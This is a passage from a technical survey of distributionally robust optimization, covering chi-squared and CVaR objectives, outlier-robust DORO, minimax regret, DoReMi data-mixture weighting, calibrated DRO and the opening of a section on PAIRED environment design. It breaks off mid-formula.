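Let r(z) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of example z, so that r = 1 leaves the example unchanged. In the convention of Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, the chi-squared divergence between the reweighted distribution Q and the data distribution P is

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(r(z)-1)^2\big].$$

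The uncertainty set is a divergence ball, which contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ. As with CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, the search over weights has a dual form with a single unknown, the threshold η:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\}.$$

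The CVaR formula has no square or root, and its constant is 1/α. Under both methods, examples with losses below η have no influence. CVaR weights the rest equally, while chi-squared DRO weights them in proportion to how far their losses exceed η. Hashimoto and colleagues tune η as a hyperparameter. With η fixed, the objective is an ordinary average that stochastic gradient descent can minimize.

Both objectives bound the worst-group loss if α is no larger than the smallest group's share. Multiplying the weights of that group's examples by 1/α and all others by zero gives exactly the distribution of the group. CVaR allows factors of up to 1/α, so its worst case is at least as bad as this group's loss, and larger groups need smaller factors. For α up to one half, none of the factors that CVaR allows differs from 1 by more than 1/α − 1. A chi-squared ball with radius ρ = ½(1/α − 1)² therefore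 contains all of CVaR's distributions, and

$$\max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

This ball is much larger than it needs to be. With α = 0.1, the distribution of the smallest group has a divergence of only 4.5, but the radius is 40.5. With that radius, an adversary can put all its weight on the worst 1.2% of the data.

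The bounds are tight when every example in a group has the same loss, as with model A from the earlier example (0.1 on the common group, 1.0 on the rare 5%). But if another 5% of the data are mislabeled members of the common group with a loss of 3, the bounds are no longer tight. The common group's average loss is only 0.25, well below the rare group's 1.0, but CVaR at 0.05 is 3, and the adversary puts no weight on the rare group.

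### Why the ball can lead back to the ordinary classifier

Another objection applies even to clean data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, in classification, DRO over a divergence ball tends toward the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

The argument is clearest for the error rate, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. All mistakes then have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting one above another. It can give all mistakes one weight and all correct answers another, and the worst-case error depends on the model only through its ordinary error rate p. For the chi-squared ball, it works out as

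$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

until it reaches 1. With ρ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 40% and one of 20% becomes 60%. A model with a higher ordinary error rate never has a lower worst-case error, so minimizing one amounts to minimizing the other.

Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of every group, and another is wrong on 55% of a group that makes up a tenth of the data and on 5% of everything else. Both average 10% error. Both also have a worst-case error of 40%, although the second model has the weakness that DRO should penalize. Choosing between models by their worst-case error on validation data is therefore no better than choosing by average accuracy, which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found to work badly.

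Training normally uses a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, in place of the error rate. Hu and colleagues show that if the model class contains every possible function and the data distribution is known, DRO with such a loss still has a solution that predicts the most probable label for every input. Suppose 70% of the examples for some input are positive, but the DRO solution predicts "negative". This could only be optimal if the adversary gave each negative example more than 7/3 times the weight of each positive one. But a model that predicts "negative" has a higher loss on the positive examples, so the adversary could increase the total loss by moving some weight to them. This would also make the weights more equal, bringing the distribution closer to the training data and keeping it inside the ball, so the original weights could not have been the worst case.

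Real models are more limited and have finite data. For these, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of DRO, a point where its gradient vanishes, is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss. A loss is steeper than ℓ if its derivative with respect to the prediction ŷ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y}=h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y},$$

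where h is nonnegative and never decreases as the loss rises. The adversary's weight on an example depends only on the example's loss, so one can absorb the weight into the loss function.

For a ball based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, the weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for correct predictions. If γ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1 + e^(−m), and multiplying the loss's derivative by it gives −e^(−m), the derivative of the exponential loss e^(−m). The derivative's magnitude never exceeds 1 under the logistic loss, but it is about 20 under the exponential loss for a confident mistake with m = −3.

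Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it makes training more sensitive to outliers without making the classifier robust to a change in the data. That conclusion is a little too strong for practice, because two losses can lead to different classifiers when the model can't represent the ideal one or training stops early. On CelebA, for example, Zhai and colleagues found that CVaR raised accuracy on the worst of 16 overlapping groups from 53.9% to 66.4%, though average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%.

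### Tying the weights together

The proofs depend on the adversary being able to weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues therefore require the user to sort the examples into categories, and let the adversary change only their proportions. The categories might be class labels, subtypes of a class, or the times and places of data collection. This is close to group DRO, except that the new proportions must stay within a divergence ball around the original ones.

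For a small chi-squared ball, the worst-case error over categories z with shares p(z) is

$$R+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

where R is the average error and R_z the error on category z. The second term is proportional to the spread of errors between categories. With ρ = 0.5 and the two groups above as categories, the evenly wrong model now scores 10% and the lopsided one scores 25%.

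Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with linear models, using class labels as the categories. The table gives the error rates in percent for four of the datasets. The worst-case rate is the highest error over all class proportions within a Kullback-Leibler ball.

| | ERM, average | Per-example DRO, average | Category DRO, average | ERM, worst case | Per-example DRO, worst case | Category DRO, worst case |
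|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Category DRO does best on the worst-case measure, as expected, because it trains directly for it. The results for per-example DRO are more informative. Across these eight comparisons and four more with subtypes as categories, per-example DRO had a lower worst-case error than ERM only on blood and letter, and its average error was higher than ERM's in all twelve.

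### What outliers do to training

Real data also contain mislabeled examples and others that no good model should fit. These tend to have high losses, so the adversary gives them more weight, just as an adversary choosing mazes to produce low returns would choose unsolvable ones.

Zhai and colleagues examined this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The DRO training and test losses still fell steadily, which suggests that the optimization was working.

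They then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss, and retrained from scratch on the rest. After five rounds, 4,049 cases remained. On this reduced set, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. When Zhai and colleagues flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, but both DRO methods again became unstable and much less accurate.

The second half of the experiment is more convincing because the flipped labels are known errors, whereas most of the 1,000 deleted cases may be correctly labelled. ERM predicts reoffending correctly only about 69% of the time, so many of the worst-fitted cases are probably people who did the opposite of what their records suggested. Deleting them makes the training data more predictable even if their labels are correct. But the result does show that DRO handles ordinary unpredictability no better than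 errors, since both produce high losses that further training cannot remove.

### DORO on a batch of ten

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose is DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization. It assumes that a fraction ε of the training data may be outliers. Before the adversary chooses its weights, the learner discards whichever fraction ε makes the adversary's worst case least bad:

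$$\inf_{P'}\ \sup_{Q:\,D(Q\|P')\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\qquad\text{with}\qquad P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P.$$

Here P′ is the part of the data that the learner keeps and P̃ is the part it discards, which consists of the examples with the highest losses. In practice the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the examples by loss.
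3. Set aside the εn examples with the highest losses, rounding down.
4. Find the threshold η that minimizes the dual form of CVaR or chi-squared DRO on the remaining examples.
5. Change the model's parameters slightly to lower that objective, keeping η fixed.

The table shows each example's weight in a batch of ten, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5 chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Loss | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
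|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR with DORO | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain CVaR averages the five highest losses to get 2.2, and the two largest contribute almost three quarters of that. DORO drops those two and averages the worst half of the remaining eight, which gives (1.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.9. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 solves step 4. For example, at η = 0.4 the excesses are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dual form gives 2 × (2.0/8) + 0.4 = 0.9.

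Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved every DRO result, but several of the gains are small. For chi-squared DRO on CelebA, the gain of 0.6 points is well within the margin of error. Training also became steadier but still varied widely. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, compared with 8.6 for ERM.

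These figures also rely on group labels. The training algorithm doesn't use them, but Zhai and colleagues used those in the validation set to choose α, ε and the stopping time. They tried several ways of selecting a model without the labels, including by lowest CVaR or lowest DORO objective, and found none of them satisfactory. In an application with no recorded groups, the results would probably be worse.

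### Can an algorithm tell a minority from an error?

Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers, because examples planted by an attacker can look like a minority group with high losses. Zhai and colleagues present DORO as such an algorithm.

Losses alone can't distinguish errors from correct examples of a rare group. Suppose 1% of the transcripts in a speech dataset don't match what a standard speaker would have said. They could be typing errors or accurate transcripts of people with a rare accent. Both can produce the same losses, but training should ignore the errors and concentrate on the accented speech. Discarding the examples with the highest losses is therefore appropriate only if they are errors.

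DORO reselects which examples to discard in each batch, so a discarded example can return later. This helps if the model improves on a group by learning from other groups. If it doesn't, the group keeps the highest losses, so DORO keeps discarding it and the model never learns from it.

On CelebA, it is hard to discard outliers and still protect the smallest group, which makes up about 0.8% of the training data. DORO worked best with ε = 0.5%, which is enough to discard more than half of that group, and many of the runs used ε = 1%, enough to discard all of it. Worst-group accuracy rose at first as ε increased, so the discarded examples can't all have been useful. But it fell again at higher values, as one would expect if DORO had begun to discard examples it needed to learn the worst group.

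The theory doesn't remove the concern either. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities: three times the CVaR version of the DORO objective, and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With α = 0.008 and ε = 0.005, the second quantity is about 27σ. But the limit on the average squared loss already implies that a group with a share of α can't have an average loss above σ/√α, which is about 11σ. For a group this small, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing that its own assumption doesn't. It becomes useful only when outliers are much rarer than members of the smallest group.

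### A mean that trimming cannot find

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, criticize DORO on other grounds. Zhai and colleagues prove their guarantees for the model that minimizes the DORO objective, but not that their algorithm finds this model. Li and colleagues argue that the algorithm can fail even at estimating the mean of a set of points.

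In their example, the loss is the squared distance from the estimate to a data point, and α = 1, so CVaR becomes a plain average and only the trimming remains. The clean points follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. When d is large, nearly all of them lie about √d from their mean of zero. An attacker replaces a fraction ε of the data with copies of a single point, also at distance √d, so the copies are no farther out than the rest.

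With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the outliers are at distance 100 along one axis, and the average of all the data is at 10 on that axis. If the algorithm starts there, each outlier has a loss of 90² = 8,100, while a typical clean point has a loss of about 10,000 + 10² = 10,100. The trimming step therefore discards clean points and keeps every outlier. The outliers then make up a ninth of the remaining data, so the average moves to about 11, farther from the true mean, and repeating the procedure doesn't correct this.

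The example leaves out the reweighting part of DRO and assumes an attacker who places the outliers deliberately, so it doesn't predict what happens with random labeling errors in photographs. It does show that high loss is an unreliable sign of an outlier once outliers have influenced the model. Li and colleagues also object that DORO's guarantees assume limits on the losses rather than on the data. For estimating a mean, this gives an error of order ε^(1/4), while known methods achieve ε^(3/4) under comparable conditions. Ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.32 and 0.03 at ε = 0.01.

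Their own method separates the two problems. It treats outliers as damage to the training data and uses DRO only for changes that occur afterward. The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far the adversary may move the data points on average. For linear models with suitable convex losses, such as the logistic loss, the worst case then has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(w;x,y)]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert.$$

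Here P₀ is the clean distribution, w contains the model's parameters, and ζ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. The adversary reduces to a penalty on large parameters, and no example receives extra weight for having a high loss.

To minimize this objective with contaminated data, the algorithm needs a reliable average of the inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, at every step. It finds the direction in which the weighted inputs vary most and reduces the influence of those farthest out along it. In the example above, the clean points have variance 1 in every direction, but the outliers raise the variance along their own axis to about 900, which makes them easy to detect.

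Li and colleagues prove that this method runs in polynomial time and comes within an amount proportional to √ε of the best achievable objective, even if the attacker can inspect the data before replacing a fraction ε of them. The proof covers linear models with convex losses, not neural networks. The method also addresses a different problem than Hashimoto and colleagues do. Apart from the penalty, its objective is again an average over the clean data, so an unlabeled minority counts only in proportion to its share.

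## Subtracting the best achievable loss

Noise can misdirect DRO even when every label is correct, because the adversary also puts weight on losses that no model can reduce. DORO discards high-loss examples. Agarwal and Zhang instead keep all the data and have the adversary score by regret, which is the loss minus the best achievable loss.

### A constant and a coin flip

In their main example, a single estimate has to serve for two distributions. The first always produces 0.1. The second is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The loss is the squared error, and the only candidate estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. On the coin, 0.3 has a loss of 0.09 when the outcome is 0 and 0.49 when it is 1, for an average of 0.29.

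| Estimate | Loss on constant | Loss on coin | Worst loss | Regret on constant | Regret on coin | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 and minimax regret chooses 0.3. Both candidates have a high loss on the coin, mostly because no estimate can have a loss below 0.25, which is the loss at the coin's true mean of 0.5. Compared with 0.3, DRO's choice lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21.

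If the estimate can be any number, DRO gives 0.5, ignoring the constant, while minimax regret still gives 0.3, halfway between the two means. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) proves a general version of this for regression on data from several sources. With squared error, the DRO solution is a weighted average of the sources' best models, and a source that is much noisier than the rest gets all the weight. The minimax regret solution is the center of the smallest circle that encloses those models, however noisy each source is.

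Wang and colleagues prefer a third score, which compares a model's loss with the loss from always predicting zero. Its solution doesn't depend on the noise either, and is easier to compute than the minimax regret solution, which can be NP-hard to find if the designer restricts which mixtures of sources are plausible. But this score favors predictions near zero, and in the coin example it gives 0.1.

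### When DRO makes the better choice

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that is unfavorable to their own method. It has three models and two distributions, and the losses below use 0.01 for the paper's small constant ε.

| Model | Loss on first | Loss on second | Worst loss | Regret on first | Regret on second | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
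| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, which is 0.01 better than model 3 on the first distribution and 0.5 worse on the second. DRO selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

Model 1 causes the problem because it sets a benchmark of zero on the first distribution, which the other two models cannot approach. Without model 1, model 3's worst regret would drop to 0.01 while model 2's stayed at 0.5, so minimax regret would also select model 3. Neither rule would choose model 1, yet including it changes the decision, just as the hot chocolate did for the ice cream vendor. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting can produce such cases in practice. For example, a flexible model that memorizes a small group would set an unrealistically low benchmark for that group.

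### The guarantee and the cost of the benchmark

Suppose the learner has n training examples, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and no candidate distribution gives any example more than B times its original weight. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with high probability, the model θ̂ with the lowest worst-case regret on the training data satisfies

$$\sup_{P}\ \mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \inf_{\theta}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathrm{Regret}_P(\theta) + O\Big(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

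leaving out factors for the complexity of the model class and the number of distributions. If some model does almost as well on every distribution as a specialist trained for it, the learned model will too, given enough data.

The corresponding DRO guarantee bounds the loss on every distribution only by the worst-case loss. If two distributions have the same mean but variances of 0.01 and 0.1, the regret guarantee bounds the loss on the first near 0.01, while the DRO guarantee bounds it only at about 0.1. The different guarantees don't necessarily mean different models, since both methods would train the model to predict the shared mean here.

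Regret can also be easier to estimate from data, because the difference in loss between two similar models varies much less from example to example than either loss does. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the error term improves from 1/√n to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case where DRO's worst-case loss converges no faster than about 1/√n.

The benchmarks make the method computationally intensive. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm first fits a separate model to each distribution. It then alternates between fitting a model to the current mixture and raising the weights of the distributions with high regret. Each round is a complete training run, and they suggest n² rounds for n examples to make the optimization error negligible, which is 100 million runs for 10,000 examples.

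Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace the complete runs with small updates. For m distributions, their simplest method has three stages:

1. Train one model per distribution, using T examples for each.
2. Estimate each model's loss on T new examples from its distribution.
3. Run group DRO for T steps with these estimates subtracted from the losses, drawing one new example from every distribution at each step.

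The total is 3mT examples, or 300,000 for ten distributions and T = 10,000. The error is of order √(log m / T), so the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate as for the best group DRO methods on raw loss. A second version trains the specialists and the shared model side by side, so the user can stop at any time. Its benchmarks start too high because the specialists have had little training, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this slows convergence only slightly.

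The proofs assume convex losses and, in the basic version, equal amounts of data from every distribution. A group with few examples may get a poor specialist. This makes its benchmark too high and its regret too low, so the adversary gives the group too little weight.

### A separate baseline for each topic

Researchers in language modeling were already subtracting baselines before Agarwal and Zhang analyzed the idea. A language model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that word. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, found that a model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. The perplexity rose to 43 when reviews made up 10% of the training data and news made up the rest.

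News is more varied than reviews, so its loss is higher even for an ideal model. In a simplified version of the paper's example, reviews consist of two equally common sentences and news of four. ERM gives reviews a total probability of 10%, their share of the data. DRO on the raw loss gives every sentence the same probability, so reviews get a third. Subtracting the best achievable loss on each topic gives each topic half the probability, which makes the model equally far from ideal on both.

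For topic z with true distribution P_z, the expected baselined loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the topic's distribution to the model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_z}\big[\log P_z(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(P_z\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The true distribution is unknown, so Oren and colleagues estimated each topic's best loss with its own bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Bigram models are poor language models, but if they overestimate the best loss by the same amount on every topic, the worst topic stays the same. A clustering algorithm sorted the sentences into ten topics, and the adversary could raise each topic's share by a factor of up to 1/α.

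On the mixture with 10% reviews, this method lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ERM, reversing about half of the increase caused by the news data. It also lowered perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Training concentrated almost entirely on news when the baseline was removed. Without topics, the adversary could pick out individual sentences, many of them garbled, and the perplexity exceeded 80.

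### DoReMi: using the adversary's weights to choose data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a baselined loss for another purpose. Developers pretrain language models on a mixture of domains, such as web pages, books and code, and must decide how much of each to include. DoReMi sets these proportions in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and average the adversary's domain weights over all training steps.
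3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled with those average weights.

At each update in step 2, the algorithm computes an excess loss for each domain, which is the average of max(ℓ_proxy − ℓ_ref, 0) over the domain's tokens (words or pieces of words). It then applies group DRO's weight update to these excess losses, with η = 1, and mixes in 0.1% of the uniform distribution so that no domain's weight falls to zero. The user keeps the final weights rather than the robust model, which is the main output of ordinary group DRO.

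Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a dataset with 22 domains. They used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to set the proportions for a model with 8 billion. Some of the proportions changed drastically:

| Domain | Default share (%) | DoReMi share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2 | 60.6 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| StackExchange | 9.3 | 1.5 |
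| PubMed Central | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| ArXiv | 10.5 | 0.4 |

The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default proportions. The default model needed 2.6 times as many steps to reach its final accuracy as the new model needed to match it. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. Perplexity fell on all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that extra training on the other domains improves performance on these too.

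The subtraction seems to have been important. The gains were smaller when the adversary used only the proxy's loss, which favors the hardest domains, or only the negative of the reference model's loss, which favors the easiest.

Excess loss over a reference model is not regret, however, because the reference is not the best achievable model. If the reference does badly on a domain because it was trained on little data from it, DoReMi treats the domain as inherently hard. Clipping also makes zero the lowest possible excess loss, and the reference model scores zero on every domain, so a proxy of the same size could solve the minimax problem by copying the reference. Every choice of weights would then be equally good for the adversary. The weights that DoReMi returns must therefore depend on how quickly the proxy catches up with the reference on each domain during training. Xie and colleagues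 did find that the weights changed mostly near the beginning. DoReMi is better understood as a heuristic that borrows an algorithm from DRO than as the solution to a worst-case problem.

Larger proxies didn't make the method more reliable. With 1 billion parameters, the proxy was worse than an ordinarily trained model of the same size on all 22 domains, and its domain weights favored a different collection of web text. Those weights still helped the 8-billion-parameter model, but less than the weights from the smaller proxy.

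### What later work on data mixtures found

The published weights did not carry over well to other models. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tested two sets of DoReMi weights for the Pile. One lowered perplexity by about 2.5% relative to the default proportions, and the other barely changed it.

Results also depend heavily on the reference model. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), DoReMi had a loss of 1.20 on a programming benchmark when the reference used proportional sampling, but 3.74 when it used uniform sampling. The proportions used for the OLMo models gave 1.02. A reference that sees a small domain many times can reach a very low loss there, which would lead DoReMi to give that domain too much weight.

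*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several mixing methods on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. No existing method, including DoReMi, consistently had a lower average perplexity than giving every source an equal share, and the worst result was 6.9 points higher. The paper also shows that each method's updates imply an assumption about how training on one source affects the loss on another. DoReMi's updates imply that there is no effect between sources, although Xie and colleagues partly attribute its success to such effects. The comparison used average perplexity, so it doesn't show how well DoReMi controls the largest excess loss.

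More recent comparisons are mixed. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.45 points over the natural proportions. But the gain means little because the score was still only 25.62%, when guessing would be expected to give 25%. DoReMi also had the lowest overall perplexity in that comparison. It tended to favor domains with plenty of data, though one might expect a method designed for the worst case to do the opposite. In *TANDEM* (2026), a newer method did about as well as its competitors when data was abundant and significantly better when it was scarce. It multiplied the shares of five small domains by roughly two to four without repeating their text so often that the model overfitted.

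Some developers now set proportions without an adversary. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They train many small models, each on a different fixed mixture, and fit a regression that predicts performance on 52 tasks from the proportions. They then choose the mixture with the best predicted average. The procedure requires three small models for each domain plus three more, so 24 domains take 75 runs, compared with two for DoReMi. However, it measures how domains affect one another and can limit how often any text repeats. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system, which brought large gains in coding and mathematics but also small losses on several common-sense tasks that an average can hide.

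### Calibration constants and data mixtures

Regret, baselined loss and DoReMi's excess loss all subtract a number from each group's loss. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, study the general form, which they call calibrated DRO:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P}\ \big\{R_P(\theta)-r_P\big\}.$$

The calibration constants r_P determine how the adversary compares losses on different distributions. For convex losses and finitely many distributions, choosing the constants amounts to choosing a fixed training mixture. Raising a distribution's constant has the same effect as lowering its share of the data. In the example with the constant and the coin, the three scores discussed above correspond to three mixtures:

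| Score | r for the constant | r for the coin | Estimate | Equivalent training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Coin only |
| Regret | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Half of each |
| Improvement over predicting zero | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Constant only |

One direction of the result holds even for neural networks. Suppose a model is at a local minimum of the loss on some mixture, and each r_P is fixed at that model's loss on P. Then every calibrated loss is zero. A small change to the model that made the largest calibrated loss negative would lower the loss on every distribution, and therefore on the mixture, which is impossible at a local minimum. So any model trained to a local minimum on a fixed mixture, including by ERM, is also a local solution of calibrated DRO for some choice of the constants r_P.

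In the other direction, a local solution of calibrated DRO is always a stationary point of the loss on some mixture of the distributions, but not necessarily a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with losses of tanh(1+w) and tanh(1−w), plus a tiny term that keeps the solutions finite. The larger loss has a local minimum at w = 0, where both losses are 0.76. Moving to w = 1 raises the larger loss to 0.96 but lowers the average to 0.48, so training on an equal mixture moves away from the DRO solution. The usual algorithms, which adjust weights and then reduce the weighted loss, would also miss it. Słowik and Bottou expect this to be rare in large networks, because their loss surfaces seldom curve downward strongly, but they have no proof. In practice, they see no substantial difference between running such an algorithm and training on a well-chosen mixture.

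The equivalence does not determine which mixture or constants to choose, and Słowik and Bottou argue that no choice is right for every problem. Setting all the constants to zero favors whichever group has the highest loss, even if the cause is a bad camera and a tiny improvement on that group makes the model much worse on the others. The size adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds is also a calibration, with r_P = −C/√n_g. Constants have a practical advantage over mixture weights because they are in the same units as the loss, so a designer can say how much worse the model may do on one group than on another.

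As a starting point, Słowik and Bottou recommend subtracting from each group's loss the best loss achievable on that group alone, which turns calibrated DRO into minimax regret over the groups. If a group has too little data to train its own model, they suggest adding data from the other groups at a reduced weight and choosing that weight by validation on the group.

They also advise checking whether these benchmarks are acceptable before running DRO. Suppose the best achievable error rate of a speech recognizer is 5% for one accent and 30% for another, because the recordings of the second are poor. A model with error rates of 6% and 31% has a regret of one percentage point on each, but it fails the second group of speakers. No shared model can beat a correctly estimated benchmark, so the remedy has to be better recordings or a better class of models. After deployment, the designers should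 look through the worst errors for groups they missed, and repeat the procedure if they find one.

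## An adversary that builds mazes: PAIRED and its successors

Losses that no model can reduce are a bigger problem when the adversary builds its own levels. A dataset contains a limited number of mislabeled examples, but a maze generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails can build an impossible maze for every episode. Environment design therefore needed an objective like regret from the start. Its best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate regret and search for levels where it is high.

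### Levels that no agent can solve

A plain minimax adversary, whose score is the negative of the agent's return, favors mazes with a walled-off goal, because every policy gets a return of zero in them. Such a maze corresponds to an outlier like a mislabeled photograph, which has a high loss under every good model.

However, a wrong label changes the model in the wrong direction, while an impossible maze usually doesn't change the learner at all, because every action leads to the same return. With other reward schemes, impossible levels can do harm. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated two-legged walker that loses 100 points if it falls. They suggest that on very difficult terrain an agent may learn only to avoid falling, without trying to walk forward.

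Dennis and colleagues observed the failure in the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints, and the limit on these torques rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

An example with three levels and invented returns shows how regret avoids this:

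| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Minimax score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.90 | 0.05 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary puts all its weight on the unsolvable level, because 0 is the highest score in its column. An adversary that maximizes regret puts all its weight on the hard level. Even if it spread its weight in proportion to regret, the hard level would get 92%, the easy one 8% and the unsolvable one nothing.

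### Two agents and a level generator

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, replaces the unknown best returns with those of a second agent. It trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to end up with, the antagonist attempts the same levels, and the generator builds them. A round of training has four steps:

1. The generator builds a maze, placing one object at a time.
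2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The generator's reward is the estimated regret. The antagonist learns to raise the estimate and the protagonist learns to lower it, which each can do by earning more in the maze.

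If each agent makes k attempts, with returns U^A for the antagonist and U^P for the protagonist, the estimate for level λ is

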